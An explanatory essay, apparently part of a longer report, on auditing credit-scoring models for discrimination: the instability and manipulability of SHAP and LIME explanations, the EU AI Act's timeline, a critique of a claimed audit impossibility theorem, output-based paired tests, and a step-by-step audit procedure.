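The AI Act generally classifies systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that the postponed sections classify as high-risk, so it is unclear whether applicants can already rely on it.

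Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 requires providers to disclose that SHAP audits are unreliable for correlated features. The article covers foreseeable circumstances in which using the AI system may endanger fundamental rights. They interpret this to include weaknesses in an audit method, but that is not settled law. The case for disclosure is stronger when the provider supplies SHAP explanations as part of its product.

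### Checking for a proxy

A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected attribute, such as ethnicity. Suppose an auditor suspects that the debt ratio is a proxy and flags any model in which the ratio has a higher average absolute SHAP score than income. In the credit example, the auditor would flag the retrained model but not the deployed one.

Caraker and colleagues generalize this in what they call a fairness-audit impossibility theorem. Let $\mu$ be the average gap in importance between the suspected proxy and an ordinary feature over many training runs, and $\sigma$ the gap's standard deviation. Under the theorem, if the features are correlated and $|\mu|$ is less than $z\sigma$, where $z$ is a conventional cutoff such as 1.96, an audit of one trained model flags the proxy with a probability of about one half. Two audits of separately trained models therefore disagree about half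 the time.

The second condition is too weak to support that conclusion. If the gap is normally distributed, the same paper's formula for flips gives the following results for four gaps, all of which satisfy the condition.

| Average gap | One model reverses the average order | Two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 43% |
| 1σ | 16% | 27% |
| 1.9σ | 3% | 6% |

The audit is a coin flip only when the two features are equally important on average. The theorem includes an error term for gaps that are not normally distributed, but for a single model the paper's bound on that error is never below 0.47, so at best the theorem places the probability between 0.03 and 0.97. For two perfectly interchangeable features, the swapping argument in the paper's main proof does give exactly one half.

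The randomness comes from training, so two auditors who compute exact SHAP scores for the same deployed model with the same background data will agree. In one of the paper's examples, postal code is the third most important feature in one model and the eighth in a retrained one. Both audits could be right, because the two models may rely on postal codes to different degrees. The theorem is therefore a warning to a regulator who approves a training procedure after auditing one model, or to a bank that relies on last year's audit after retraining.

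According to the paper, an audit with three protected attributes would identify all three proxies correctly only one time in eight. This calculation assumes the three results are independent, although they come from the same model. It also assumes each comparison has a correct answer, but two equally important features have no correct order.

More fundamentally, the ranking doesn't measure discrimination. Suppose one ethnic group earns $500 less per month on average and has a debt ratio 5 points higher. The deployed model lowers the group's average score by 15 points for income and 5 for debt ratio, while the retrained model lowers it by 5 for income and 15 for debt ratio. Both models produce a 20-point gap, but the audit flags only the retrained one.

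If the group instead had average incomes but the same higher debt ratio, the gap would be 5 points under the deployed model and 15 under the retrained one. The auditor needs to measure the gap as well as the features that produce it.

The legal importance of such a gap has changed in the US. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a lender's practices could be illegal if they had discriminatory effects, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. An April 2026 rule removed this test, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on July 21, but fair-housing groups and others are challenging it in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 2027. The law firm Steptoe notes that many state laws still allow claims based on discriminatory effects. Intentional discrimination is still illegal under federal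 law.

### When the lender wants to mislead

The instability described so far is accidental, but explanations can also be manipulated deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) shows how to build a model that relies on a protected feature while its LIME and SHAP explanations point to harmless ones. An auditor therefore can't clear a lender based on a low score for race if the lender had the motive and opportunity to hide that it used race.

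Stability tests don't protect against misleading explanations, because a misleading explanation can be the same on every run. Averaging repeated runs would only estimate the wrong explanation more precisely. Tests that compare explanations with the model's recorded decisions are more useful. One such test, AXE, detected every decoy that Rawal and colleagues tried.

A lender may be able to produce a favourable explanation without a specially built model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers explanations supplied by a party whose interests conflict with the recipient's. Different explanation methods and settings often give different answers, and there is no agreed way to choose between them, so the supplier can pick a favourable one. The paper concludes that such explanations cannot achieve the transparency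 the law aims for.

Instability makes it easier for a lender to present an explanation that omits a suspected proxy. Suppose the proxy appears among the top three features in 90% of SHAP runs. A lender that tries 20 random seeds has an 88% chance of finding at least one top-three list without it. The auditor should therefore choose both the seed and the background rows, because a lender that controls either could pick one that gives a convenient result.

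An explanation that incriminates the lender is more credible than one that clears it, because the lender had no reason to invent it. An incriminating explanation could still be wrong by accident, so the auditor should confirm that the model's decisions depend on the feature it highlights.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that post-hoc explainers are structurally incapable of certifying a fair decision process. They define fairness as a condition on the explanations $E(X)$ themselves:

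$$P(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{\mathrm{rel}}=x,\ A=a) = P(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{\mathrm{rel}}=x,\ A=b)$$

Here $A$ is the protected attribute and $X_{\mathrm{rel}}$ contains the features relevant to the task. In words, two applicants who differ only in their protected group should get the same kind of explanation. Equal outcomes aren't enough, as one of their examples shows. Two otherwise identical applicants are both approved, but the model penalizes one group more for debt and rewards the other more for income.

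The comparison depends on which features count as relevant, which is a legal and ethical choice that an explainer's output cannot determine. If the debt ratio counts as relevant, the comparison is between applicants with equal debt ratios, so it cannot reveal that the debt ratio is a proxy. If it doesn't count, a lender may object that debt is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

### Testing the outputs directly

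An auditor who can query a model can test its decisions without an explainer. In a paired test, the auditor changes one feature of an application, such as ethnicity or postal code, and checks whether the decision changes. The auditor can also compare approval or error rates across groups of real applicants.

Both have ordinary margins of error. If the bank approves 60% of 1,000 applicants in one group and 55% of 1,000 in another, the gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 9.3. The auditor can report that range without choosing a kernel width or background data.

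Direct tests also need fewer queries. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) lists the default number of queries for explaining one prediction as 500 for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Explaining 1,000 applications would take 500,000 queries with SHAP or 5 million with LIME, while a paired test of one feature on the same applications takes 2,000.

A paired test covers only the changes the auditor thought of, though attributions can help by suggesting which features to test. It can also create unrealistic applicants, for example by raising income without lowering the debt ratio. A group comparison shows that a gap exists but not which features produce it. It also requires data on group membership, and Regulation B limits what protected information lenders may collect.

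Some auditors have no access to the model and see only its past decisions. They often train a second model to imitate the first and explain the imitation. The *Rule of Thumb* paper warns that a company can contest the result by pointing to another imitation with different explanations. Its own method instead measures how well each feature predicts the recorded decisions when the other features may be missing:

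$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the recorded decision, $J$ is a random subset of features, $f_j$ is the learned contribution of feature $j$, $G$ is a constant, and, for yes-or-no decisions, $F$ converts the total into a probability. The method needs no new queries, and it can include information the model never received, such as ethnicity.

Rule of Thumb's scores measure something different from SHAP's. For one 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset, both methods ranked glucose as most important, but age lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb and raised it according to SHAP. If a credit model used only income, Rule of Thumb could still give the debt ratio a high score, because the debt ratio helps predict the decision. A high score for ethnicity would show that decisions differ by ethnicity, but not that the model used ethnicity or a proxy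 for it.

### Keep, restrict or replace attributions

Caraker and colleagues would keep attributions and report flip rates to disclose their instability. This suits findings about a training procedure, where the flip rate is part of the finding. But in a refusal letter, a flip rate over models the bank never used would not explain why the deployed model refused the loan.

Disclosure also depends on finding the unstable pairs. To save computation, the researchers first screen for them using a single model, comparing how often its trees split on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs the screen flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of all unstable pairs. Their workflow treats SHAP from a single model as reliable if the screen flags nothing. Because the screen misses so many pairs, that result doesn't establish reliability, and an auditor should retrain the model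 before calling a ranking stable.

A more cautious approach is to use attributions only to form hypotheses, as Arends and colleagues recommend for heart traces, and to test each hypothesis by changing the input. The main risk is that a feature goes untested because it received a low score, so the auditor should test protected attributes and likely proxies whatever their scores.

Other researchers would replace explainers. Bordt and colleagues argue that other mechanisms can often better serve the aims of laws that require explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones.

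If the deployed model is interpretable, anyone can read its weights and calculate the reasons for its decisions. Those reasons can still change when the model is retrained. Both models in the credit example are simple enough to work out by hand, yet the main reason for the same refusal differs between them.

Output tests should be the main evidence about discrimination, because they measure what happens to applicants and don't depend on an explanation the lender may have chosen. Exact attributions for the deployed model are adequate for refusal letters if the bank sets the comparison group in advance and checks the reasons against the model. Neither use justifies a claim that income generally matters more than debt.

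### An audit procedure

An auditor with access to the model and its past decisions could proceed as follows:

1. **State the claim.** Write down whether it concerns the deployed model, the training procedure or the world. Set the result that would count as a failure, such as an approval gap of more than 5 points, before seeing any attributions.
2. **Identify the model.** Obtain a frozen copy and rerun at least 1,000 past applications through it. If the decisions don't match the bank's records, find out why before continuing.
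3. **Test the outputs.** Compare approval and error rates between groups, with confidence intervals. Then run paired tests on protected attributes and likely proxies, and adjust any features that must change with them.
4. **Fix the explainer's settings.** The auditor, not the bank, chooses the explainer, background rows and random seeds, and keeps a record of every run.
5. **Compute the attributions.** Use an exact method where one exists. Otherwise, increase the number of samples until repeated runs give the same leading reasons, and report any that remain tied. Repeat the calculation with a second reasonable background and report any reasons that change.
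6. **Check the reasons.** Change each leading feature by a realistic amount and rerun the model. Compare the attributions with recorded decisions as well, using a test such as AXE. Drop any reason that fails, or report it as unconfirmed.
7. **Retrain if the claim requires it.** For a claim about the training procedure, train at least 25 models with new seeds and resampled rows, and more if the leading features are close. Report the share of models that support the claim, and don't replace the deployed model's reasons with their average.
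8. **Collect new evidence for claims about the world.** Test predictive claims on people outside the original data. For causal claims, use an experiment or a study designed to identify causes.
9. **Limit the conclusion.** Name the model version, dates and population that the audit covers. Repeat steps 2 to 6 whenever the bank changes the model, and step 3 whenever its applicants change substantially.
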